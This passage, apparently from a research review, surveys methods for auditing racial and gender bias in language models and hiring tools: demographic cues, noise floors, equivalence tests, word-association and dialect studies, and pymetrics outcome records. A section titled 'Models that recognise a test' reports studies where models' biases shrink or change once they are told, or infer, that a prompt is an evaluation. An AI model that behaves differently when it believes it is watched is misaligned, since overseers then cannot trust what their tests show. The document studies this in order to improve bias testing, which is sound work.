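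Rankings can also give a misleading sign of fairness. When four copies of one application appeared together under names from different racial groups, every model ranked all four equal every time. The models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Otherwise identical applications shown side by side produce ties, even if the model would treat them differently when shown separately. To learn anything from rankings, testers need to mix applications of different quality and balance the groups across many sets.

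### Different cues for the same group

A name is only one way to signal a user's demographic group to a model. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways, using 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for medical, salary or legal advice and the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender. They signalled that a user was Black or white, and male or female, by giving a first name, stating the identity outright or including an earlier conversation with a user from that group. For race, they also rewrote some questions in African American English.

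For each prompt, they measured how far a cue moved a model's answer from its answer without any cue. They then correlated these shifts:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same race, name and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, all pairs of different cue types | 0.66 |
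| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled did. This is partly to be expected, because adding a line about the user's name could change an answer whatever the name is. Comparing the direction of the gap between groups is more useful, because it removes any effect that both groups share.

The cue used to signal a user's race or gender can change which group appears favoured in a paired test. Tonneau and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of advice, for nine combinations. In eight of the nine, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was also eight of nine for gender. A tester who used just one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

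These percentages are less alarming than they sound. The majority is not necessarily right, and many gaps were so small, especially with names, that a change of direction may make no practical difference. The eight reversals are better evidence because they are unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many prompts, even a small reversal can be statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that models often fail to pick up a cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the race of users whose prompts contained a Black cue. The table shows how often they answered "Black":

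| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Name (range across lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Cues to a user's race also carry other information. OLMo 2 never predicted that a user who wrote in African American English was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models, by 4% to 8%. The model was probably responding to the wording itself, so describing the result as a response to the user's race would misstate the cause. Speakers of the dialect would still get different advice.

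Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users provide and reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, rather than a single average. They also advise testers to check which group the model infers from each cue and what else the cue changes, such as the text's reading level.

Two names for the same group can also give different results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) had models rate invented patients' pain from 0 to 10, using two names for each combination of race and sex. Gemma 3 12B gave Greg Baker, one of the two white men, an average of 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names. Patients from other groups scored 0.133 points higher than he did, but only 0.010 points higher than the other white man, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the test, the results would have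 suggested that the model rated other groups' pain higher than white men's. A test needs at least two names per group to reveal such a difference, though Young and Matthews did not test whether this one was due to chance.

### Answers that change when nothing else does

Many testers report a flip rate, which is how often a decision changes when only the person's group changes. Some of those decisions would have changed even if the group had stayed the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, called the noise floor, in AI systems that take an invented patient through a series of steps, from triage to prescribing and referral. They ran each of 16 cases ten times without changing anything and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run.

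Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers for each decision in each case, or 4,320 pairs in all. The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers in 374 of them, or 8.7%. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The higher rate may be partly due to the prompt, which gave no criteria for caution. Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its noise floor.

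It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the remainder bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails. If a model says yes to a case with probability p, two identical requests get different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). If changing the patient's group changes the probability to q, the flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average noise floor of the two versions + (q − p)²

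Bias has little effect on the flip rate because it enters as a square. If a model says yes 60% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, the flip rate is 46%. Two identical requests for the first group would get different answers 48% of the time, so the flip rate is below this noise floor despite a bias of 10 percentage points.

The direction of the flips can show a bias that isn't apparent from their total number. In this example, 28 of every 100 pairs would favour one group and 18 the other. With enough cases, McNemar's test would detect this imbalance from one answer per version of each case. It would still miss biases that cancel out because the model favours one group in some cases and the other group equally in the rest. To find these, testers need to run both versions of each case many times.

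Testers can also reduce the noise. Setting the temperature to zero eliminated it in three of the four models Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and cut it by 89% in the fourth. But a model they accessed through a commercial service still gave different answers to the same prompt in 2.3% of pairs at that setting. Taking the majority of five answers lowered the main model's noise floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. Both methods change the system being tested, so the results apply to a real system only if it uses the same settings, including any voting.

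### No difference detected, or shown to be equal

Minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than white patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether models reproduce this disparity. The cases in their pilot included the patient's own pain rating. The models copied that rating in 61% to 100% of their answers, so patients from every group received almost the same scores. A model that copies the rating isn't judging the patient's pain, so the pilot could not have found bias in that judgement. Young and Matthews therefore removed the ratings from later cases.

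They then gave six cases to four small open-weight models, presenting each patient as a man or woman from one of four racial groups. No difference from the white male patient was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, in either pain ratings or strong opioid recommendations. But with only six cases, the opioid results were too imprecise to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so they do not show that the models recommend opioids equally to every group.

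To support that conclusion, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, meaning the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. The groups count as equal within the margin only if the whole interval lies inside it. (The method combines two tests, one against each end of the margin, and each has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% and not 95%.) With a margin of 10 percentage points, four hypothetical results would lead to these conclusions:

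| Interval for the difference | Difference detected? | Equal within the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +4 points | No | Yes |
| −22 to +18 points | No | Not shown |
| +2 to +6 points | Yes | Yes |
| +4 to +18 points | Yes | Not shown |

Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings moved from the second row to the first after they collected 3,000 more rankings. They had set a margin of 0.067 places, the largest ranking gap in the charitable-aid study. With their original data, they could rule out only a penalty against Black names larger than 0.174 places. With the additional rankings, they could rule out any penalty larger than 0.052 places, which is below the margin.

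Young and Matthews also expanded their test to 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as reasoning switched on. They added 50 cases written by a clinician and had most of the configurations assess them. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, all 238 differences in pain ratings were within half a point, and 237 were within a quarter of a point.

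The evidence on opioids was weaker. In 229 of 238 comparisons on the same cases, the rates at which a model offered an opioid were equal within 10 percentage points, but in only 170 were they equal within 5. Some of this equality arose because more than half of the configurations offered the white male patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could not have offered it much more often to anyone else.

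The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. For pain ratings, Young and Matthews' main margin was one point, half of the change that matters to patients with chronic pain. They acknowledge that this is generous for comparing groups. They also added the equivalence tests to the six-case study after seeing its results. Setting the margin beforehand, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, prevents a tester from choosing one that the data are sure to meet. The results at a margin of a quarter of a point make the choice of margin less of a concern for pain ratings than for opioids.

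The result also depends on how many comparisons the statistical correction covers. When Young and Matthews corrected only for the seven comparisons within each configuration, cue and outcome, six differences remained statistically significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men. Correcting across all 1,386 comparisons makes sense for a claim about models in general, but a hospital that uses this configuration has good reason to investigate further.

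That hospital should also test the model with its own settings, because a result from one copy of a model may not hold for another. Young and Matthews found that Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often when they ran it through a commercial service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer. The cause is unclear because the two set-ups differed in several ways. The differences between patient groups did not change detectably.

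### Models that recognise a test

If models behave better when they know they are being tested, a paired test will understate their bias in real use. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence of such a change in *Value Leakage*, although their experiment concerned a model's own values, not demographic groups. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other.

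An unbiased model would land on the good side half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro and some versions of Claude did so about 90% of the time. Betley and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model that the prompt was an evaluation of its behaviour. The bias fell in almost every model they tried. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly towards the bad side instead.

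The extra sentence told the models about a test, which is different from the models noticing one themselves, and it may have worked simply as a request to be careful. Without it, most models rarely wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, though Kimi and Qwen models did so fairly often.

Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether models recognize tests for discrimination. In a separate session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. Answering in their own words, the models described sets of identical applications under different names as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. They gave this description for only 2% of the sets that mixed applications of different quality, and never for single applications. When the question was multiple-choice, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the mixed sets. But they also picked it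 for 74% of similar sets in which race did not vary, so offering the answer evidently encouraged them to choose it.

The models' open-ended answers suggest that they seldom recognise a paired test when each application is sent separately, as it is in most paired tests. The mixed sets, which the models rarely identified as tests, also showed no significant bias, so disguising the test did not reveal a hidden preference, at least in this study.

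Bias can also change with the wording of a prompt, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open-weight models prompts about people with features such as a moustache or long hair, and measured how likely each model was to use "he", "she" or "they". They made the prompts more like a test by mentioning gender or adding an explicit instruction. In most models, about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. Test-like wording generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

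Gao and Kreiss call this behaviour a "testing mode" but do not claim that models have a separate internal state for tests. Language models reproduce patterns that fit their context, and pronouns may follow different patterns in text about gender than in other text. That could explain the shift without any awareness of a test, though Gao and Kreiss do not rule awareness out. Some of the shift is also expected, because supplying a "gendered pronoun" is a different task from supplying any word.

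The same uncertainty applies to Karvonen and Marks' hiring experiment. Company details may have produced gaps by making the prompts look less like a test or by changing the context in some other way. Adding Betley and colleagues' sentence to the realistic prompts would help separate these explanations. If the gaps stayed the same, they probably didn't depend on whether the model suspected a test. If they shrank, a tester would still have to find out whether the sentence had only made the model more careful.

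## Indirect tests through word associations and dialect

Tests that openly ask a model about stereotypes are the easiest to recognise, and alignment training covers them well. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 standard tests of this kind and found almost no bias. When a question contained too little information to tell, for example, which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, GPT-4 said 98% of the time that the answer could not be determined. It also treated groups nearly equally in Tamkin and colleagues' 70 decisions. But when asked which of a married couple, Julia and Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management, GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop.

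The likely reason is that alignment training changes how a model answers certain kinds of prompt without removing the associations it learned earlier. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argue that developers remove much open racism through data filtering and human feedback because people know to look for it. Common alignment datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally, so dialect prejudice remains after training.

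*Aligned but Blind* (2025) suggests a further mechanism. In ambiguous contexts, alignment training made models treat "black" and "white" more like colours than racial groups. If a model does not recognise that a prompt concerns race, it may not apply the behaviour it learned for such prompts in alignment training.

In an indirect test, researchers give the model a task that looks harmless, such as sorting words, instead of asking it what a group is like. They then check whether its answers follow a stereotype.

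### The word association test

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use on people. A participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys, and the score depends on how much faster the participant is when stereotyped pairs, such as "women" and "family", share a key. Instead of timing a model, Bai and colleagues gave it a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or group labels after each. In the test of gender and careers, the labels might be Julia and Ben, and the list would mix words like "wedding" and "relatives" with words like "office" and "salary". The score is

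share of Julia's words that concern family + share of Ben's words that concern work − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every word followed the stereotype and 0 means no bias. In one test, GPT-4 sorted seven sciences and seven humanities subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

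The paper is inconsistent about how to score uneven splits. In another of its examples, Julia gets 3 of 7 family words and Ben gets 6 of 7 work words, for a score of 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. That calculation divides by the length of each list, but the printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. Later replications divide by the length of the list.

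Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health. The researchers report bias on 19 of them, with the largest bias scores for race. The associations for sexual orientation, however, favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher scores. In one answer, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

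That last result probably overstates the bias against Black people. "Black" and "white" are also colours, with good and bad connotations in English that go beyond race, and *Aligned but Blind* found that aligned models tend to treat the words as colours. Bai and colleagues found a smaller bias when they used African and Arab names instead, and none when they used Asian and Hispanic names.

### Choosing between two people

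Sorting words does not itself harm anyone, so Bai and colleagues added a second test in which the model makes a decision. The model writes short profiles of two people from different groups, then assigns each to one of two roles, such as applying for an executive job or a secretarial one. The score is the share of assignments that disadvantage the marginalised group, so 0.5 means no bias.

The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word test. They refused about 20% of these prompts but none of the word lists. GPT-4 more often recommended people with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names for the lower-status job. In the callback tests described earlier, by contrast, most later models favoured Black-sounding names or showed no clear gap.

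The format may explain part of this difference. Because the model has to give someone the worse job, a slight but consistent bias can decide every case. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one person at a time, the bias shrank. The model approved of women studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. Across the stereotypes, it approved favourable assignments at similar rates for marginalised people (97%) and others (93%). But it approved unfavourable assignments for 85% of marginalised people and only 59% of others, so a yes-or-no test of only favourable assignments would have missed most of the difference.

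To test whether word scores predict decisions, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. In a logistic regression, each one-point increase in word score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made biased decisions half the time, a model with a score of 0.43 would make them about 60% of the time, and one with a score of 1 about 73%. Word scores predicted decisions better than an older measure based on embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words.

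This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of the text it continues. Sorting "wedding" under Julia could itself make the model more likely to give her the wedding workshop. The decisions also closely mirrored the word lists, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make them less realistic. A high score might be a poor predictor of a decision on an unrelated subject, or of the same decision in a separate request.

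### The same message in two dialects

Hofmann and colleagues avoided naming any group. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and paired each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where the standard version has "I am". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, the association with African American English is the average over all pairs of

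log(probability after the African American English version ÷ probability after the standard version)

If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. Speakers of different dialects often write about different things, so the researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans picked words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English most closely matched the 1933 answers and were more negative than those in any of the human studies. But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

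The dialect also affected decisions. When matching speakers to occupations, the models linked African American English most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist. More prestigious jobs generally had a weaker link with the dialect, though the strength of the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

In simulated trials, the only evidence was one text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants already found guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with Standard American English. No court would decide a case this way, so these figures are evidence of a prejudice but don't estimate its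 effect on real defendants. They also come mostly from old models. GPT-2 and RoBERTa supplied about three quarters of the set-ups behind the conviction rates, although the gap appeared in every model in that test.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models judge any unusual English negatively, but neither Appalachian English nor texts with random errors could adequately explain the stereotypes. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" to mark the near future, were each enough to evoke them, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

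To study alignment training, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which developers had also trained on human feedback. Favourability runs from −2 to 2:

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability of open stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of open stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

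Only the changes in open stereotypes were statistically significant. The gap in favourability grew from about 1.4 to 2.1 points because open answers improved while covert stereotypes stayed roughly the same. The comparison used only one pair of models and nine prompts, so it cannot rule out a modest change in covert stereotypes in either direction. It does show that improvement on direct questions does not guarantee improvement on indirect ones.

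### Dialect tests on later models

Developers have since replaced all of these models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the dialect test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked the models to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

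When the models rated tweets separately, all three gave the standard versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The researchers measured each gap by dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. By this measure, the gap was 0.59 to 0.69 for how articulate the tweets seemed, a medium effect, and below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps grew. DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about half on average and became large for every trait except determination.

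Some of these traits describe writing more than people. Calling an informal tweet unsophisticated is not necessarily a judgement of its author. Paid workers also produced the standard versions by translation, so these may be tidier than spontaneous tweets. The gaps for laziness and intelligence are harder to explain this way.

Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. This increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model in side-by-side ratings, but often not in separate ones. They present the increase as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found that open stereotypes were milder, but the two studies asked different questions. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans and asked for a description, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked for a rating of a particular text. Alignment training may have taught models to describe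 African Americans favorably without reducing their bias against the dialect.

Training a model to score both versions of a tweet equally helped only partly. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one. When Llama rated the versions separately, this training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. The effect was also inconsistent when Llama rated them side by side.

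Stereotypes can also appear in positive language. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o-mini described African Americans' upbringings in stereotyped but extremely positive terms. A test that counted only negative words would have missed these stereotypes. Like Kondapally and colleagues' study, this one used models first released in 2024, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

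### When models reason before answering

The word association test has replications on newer models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran 15 of the original stereotypes 50 times each, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The average scores were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
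|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (o3 for reasoning) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, every model still showed substantial bias. Reasoning reduced it sharply in the GPT and Claude comparisons but made no significant difference overall in Gemini or Llama. The Claude comparison gives the clearest evidence of a reduction because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT comparison used two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences between them could have contributed.

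The Llama result provides little evidence about reasoning. Llama has no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers added "let's think step by step" to the prompt. But in the same prompt they told the model to include no additional text in its response, so it had nowhere to write out any steps.

The effect of reasoning also depended on the stereotype. Claude's score for linking men with careers and women with family fell from 0.995 to 0.03, and its score for linking "black" with guilt fell from 0.98 to 0.16. Its score for skin tone, which used the labels "light" and "dark", stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that such words have many meanings unrelated to people, so models may not treat the task as one about race. Bias against old people barely changed in Claude and rose from 0.47 to 0.75 in the GPT comparison. In Gemini, where reasoning had little effect overall, the same bias fell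 from 0.87 to 0.10.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. It used neutral words that tend to appear near pleasant words, such as "restore", or near unpleasant ones, such as "cause". Reasoning did not significantly change how models sorted these words. This suggests that reasoning draws on values from alignment training, which cover well-known prejudices but not the connotations of words like "restore".

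Lower scores may not mean fairer decisions. A model that reasons about a list of Black and white labels may work out that the task is about stereotypes and then balance its answers, just as models often recognised sets of identical applications as fairness tests. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models might still have biases that appear elsewhere. In Karvonen and Marks' hiring tests, for instance, models could make biased decisions without mentioning race or gender in their written reasoning.

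Results from medical tests are less encouraging. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models in mid-2025 on 24 medical stereotypes, such as whether a model links Black patients with ignoring medical advice. The average word score was 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32 and its standard model 0.47, a difference that Jia and colleagues did not consider significant. In its written reasoning, the reasoning model often gave plausible medical justifications for stereotyped choices.

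### What an association score measures

The main objection to word scores is that an association is not a discriminatory act. A model that links "wedding" with Julia may have learned only that the stereotype exists. Bai and colleagues themselves don't want a model without these associations, because it might be unable to recognise a stereotype in someone else's writing. Their prompt also doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, so a model could follow the stereotype just because that is the most obvious way to sort the list.

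The human test behind the method is disputed too. According to Apsel and Jones, psychologists traditionally took its scores as evidence of unconscious attitudes that people could not or would not report. A newer view is that the scores reflect how often people have encountered two ideas together, whatever they believe. This view fits language models well, since they learn from which words occur together, but it makes the scores poor evidence of prejudice. Researchers also disagree about how well the human test predicts behaviour. The preprint of the word association study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), quotes a meta-analysis that found the relationship so variable that it might be better to ask when the test predicts behaviour than whether it does.

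The preprint called the word test "LLM Implicit Bias", and the published version gave it a more accurate name, "LLM Word Association Test". Both versions warn against comparing a model's score directly with a person's, because the model's score is based on the words it chooses and the person's on reaction times.

Bai and colleagues' best reply is the decision test. GPT-4 assigned people to jobs according to stereotypes, whatever the word scores mean, and earlier tests using explicit questions about stereotypes had missed this. The reply is less convincing as a defence of the word scores. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, note that measures of bias inside a model often don't match its behaviour in practical tasks. They add that the research showing this used embeddings, and that prompted word tests might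 match behaviour better.

Jia and colleagues' results cast doubt on that hope. They gave models a word task and a matching medical decision, and they report in their abstract that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices. But their odds ratios are below 1, which means that stronger associations predicted lower odds of a stereotyped decision. In DeepSeek's standard model, each additional point of word score was associated with about 83% lower odds for race and more than 94% lower odds for gender. Jia and colleagues suggest that safety training catches obvious stereotypes but misses subtle ones. Ratios this extreme could also mean that one of the two scores was coded backwards. Either way, the study does not confirm the positive link that Bai and colleagues found in GPT-4.

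The dialect experiments answer the main objection better because they test decisions directly, without relying on word scores. The same message led to different jobs and verdicts depending on its dialect. It is less certain that the models were responding to race. In Tonneau and colleagues' experiments, dialect changed the advice that models gave even though they rarely guessed that the user was Black. Speakers of the dialect would be worse off either way, but a response to the dialect alone would be closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment.

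Bai and colleagues recommend word scores as a first indicator of where to look for discrimination, but a hospital that relied on them alone could look in the wrong areas. In Jia and colleagues' tests, stereotypes about education, health insurance and occupation had an average word score of 0.56, but only about 56% of the related decisions followed the stereotype, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Religion had a word score of 0.18, yet about 70% of the related decisions followed the stereotype, the highest share of any category.

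## Outcome records from systems in use

An outcome audit examines decisions that a system has already made about real people, whereas paired and indirect tests use cases that researchers write or choose. The audit therefore captures gaps between groups from any cause, including the real differences between applicants that a paired test holds constant, but the auditor cannot easily tell one cause from another.

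### Calculating adverse impact

An auditor needs one row for each decision, listing the job or service, the decision and the person's group. An anonymous identifier lets the auditor follow a person across several decisions. The calculation doesn't require the model, its training data or any record of who deserved a favourable decision.

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The next step is to check whether chance could easily explain the gap. If two groups have n₁ and n₂ members and selection rates of s₁ and s₂, the rate for both groups together is

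p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

and the test statistic is

z = (s₂ − s₁) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce between two groups with the same underlying rate. For such groups, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow US guidance and count a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Three invented positions illustrate why both thresholds are useful:

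| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 20 (45%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Medium | 90 of 200 (45%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| Very large | 11,600 of 20,000 (58%) | 18,000 of 30,000 (60%) | 0.97 | 4.46 |

Only the medium position meets both conditions. In the small one, a single extra recommendation for a Black applicant would raise the ratio to 0.83. In the very large one, the gap is almost certainly real but much too small to draw scrutiny. A gap that doesn't draw scrutiny can still be harmful, as the field experiment by Kline and colleagues showed with its ratio of 0.92.

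The ratio also makes a disparity look small when a system accepts nearly everyone, as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo. A tool that recommends 95% of white applicants and 76% of Black applicants just reaches a ratio of 0.8, though it rejects Black applicants almost five times as often.

The 0.8 threshold comes from the federal guidelines that the EEOC is moving to rescind. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department called them unlawful and unconstitutional. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. An auditor can still run both calculations, with 0.8 or any other threshold.

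### A vendor that tested its models for bias

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

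*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics tried to remove bias from a model before deploying it. The company kept a separate test set, usually of more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and gender, with equal proportions from each group. It searched for the combination of game features that predicted best with the least bias. It deployed a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8 with cut-offs at both the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores.

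Wilson and colleagues examined the source code and data and concluded that Pymetrics did what it claimed. The company funded the study, and four of its employees are co-authors, although according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results. Bommasani and colleagues note that the auditors inspected seven models and found that all had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. The audit did not cover what happened after deployment.

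The records that Bommasani and colleagues later obtained do cover it. They contain 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied them under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from a draft but not veto the findings. The models in these records are much simpler than the language models in the earlier tests, and the records end just as employers were gaining access to capable chatbots, so the results provide little evidence about screening with language models.

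### The same records, pooled and by position

The first two columns of figures below pool all positions. The other columns treat each position separately and include only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

| Group | Recommended | Ratio to white rate | Positions tested | Met both thresholds | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) |
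| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) |

In the pooled figures, every ratio is well above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result, also using totals across positions. But the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 39,986 applications from them, or 25.9% of Black applicants' total. Fewer than a quarter of those positions received 80% of those applications. Positions with adverse impact on Asian applicants received 115,317 applications from them, or 14.7% of Asian applicants' total.

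Pooling can hide gaps because they cancel. Suppose a vendor screens for two positions, each with 500 Black and 500 white applicants:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 400 (80%) | 250 (50%) | 0.63 for white applicants |
| Finance job | 150 (30%) | 300 (60%) | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Both together | 550 (55%) | 550 (55%) | 1.00 |

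The pooled figures are equal, though each job severely disadvantages one group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains the result with a similar example of warehouse and finance jobs.

In the real data, however, large gaps against white applicants were rare, so dilution probably explains more than exact cancellation does. For example, a vendor might recommend 60% of white applicants for every position. It might also recommend 60% of Black applicants for the positions that receive three quarters of Black applications, but only 36% for the rest. The pooled Black rate would then be 54% and the pooled ratio 0.90, the same as at pymetrics, even though a quarter of Black applications went to positions with a ratio of 0.60.

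The size of the shortfall supports this explanation. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that pymetrics would have recommended 11,513 more Black applications if, in each affected position, it had recommended them at the same rate as those from the group with the highest rate. That is 29% of the Black applications to those positions. Adding them would raise the pooled Black rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. A moderate pooled gap can therefore come almost entirely from severe gaps in a minority of positions.

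People apply to particular positions, so a vendor's pooled figure may not reflect outcomes for the position an applicant chose, even if the vendor considers it a fair summary of its product. Pooling does have a practical advantage, because many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test. US guidelines are written for individual jobs, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting only pooled figures is at best an incomplete reading of them. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools, however, allow auditors to pool data from several employers. Grouping positions by occupation also hid the adverse impact, except in architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, each based on ten or fewer positions.

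The paper also reports an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants. This is lower than 52.5 ÷ 58.3, apparently because it averages the ratios of individual positions. Even white applicants have an average ratio below 1 (0.962), because another group often has the highest selection rate for a position.

### Many tests and small groups

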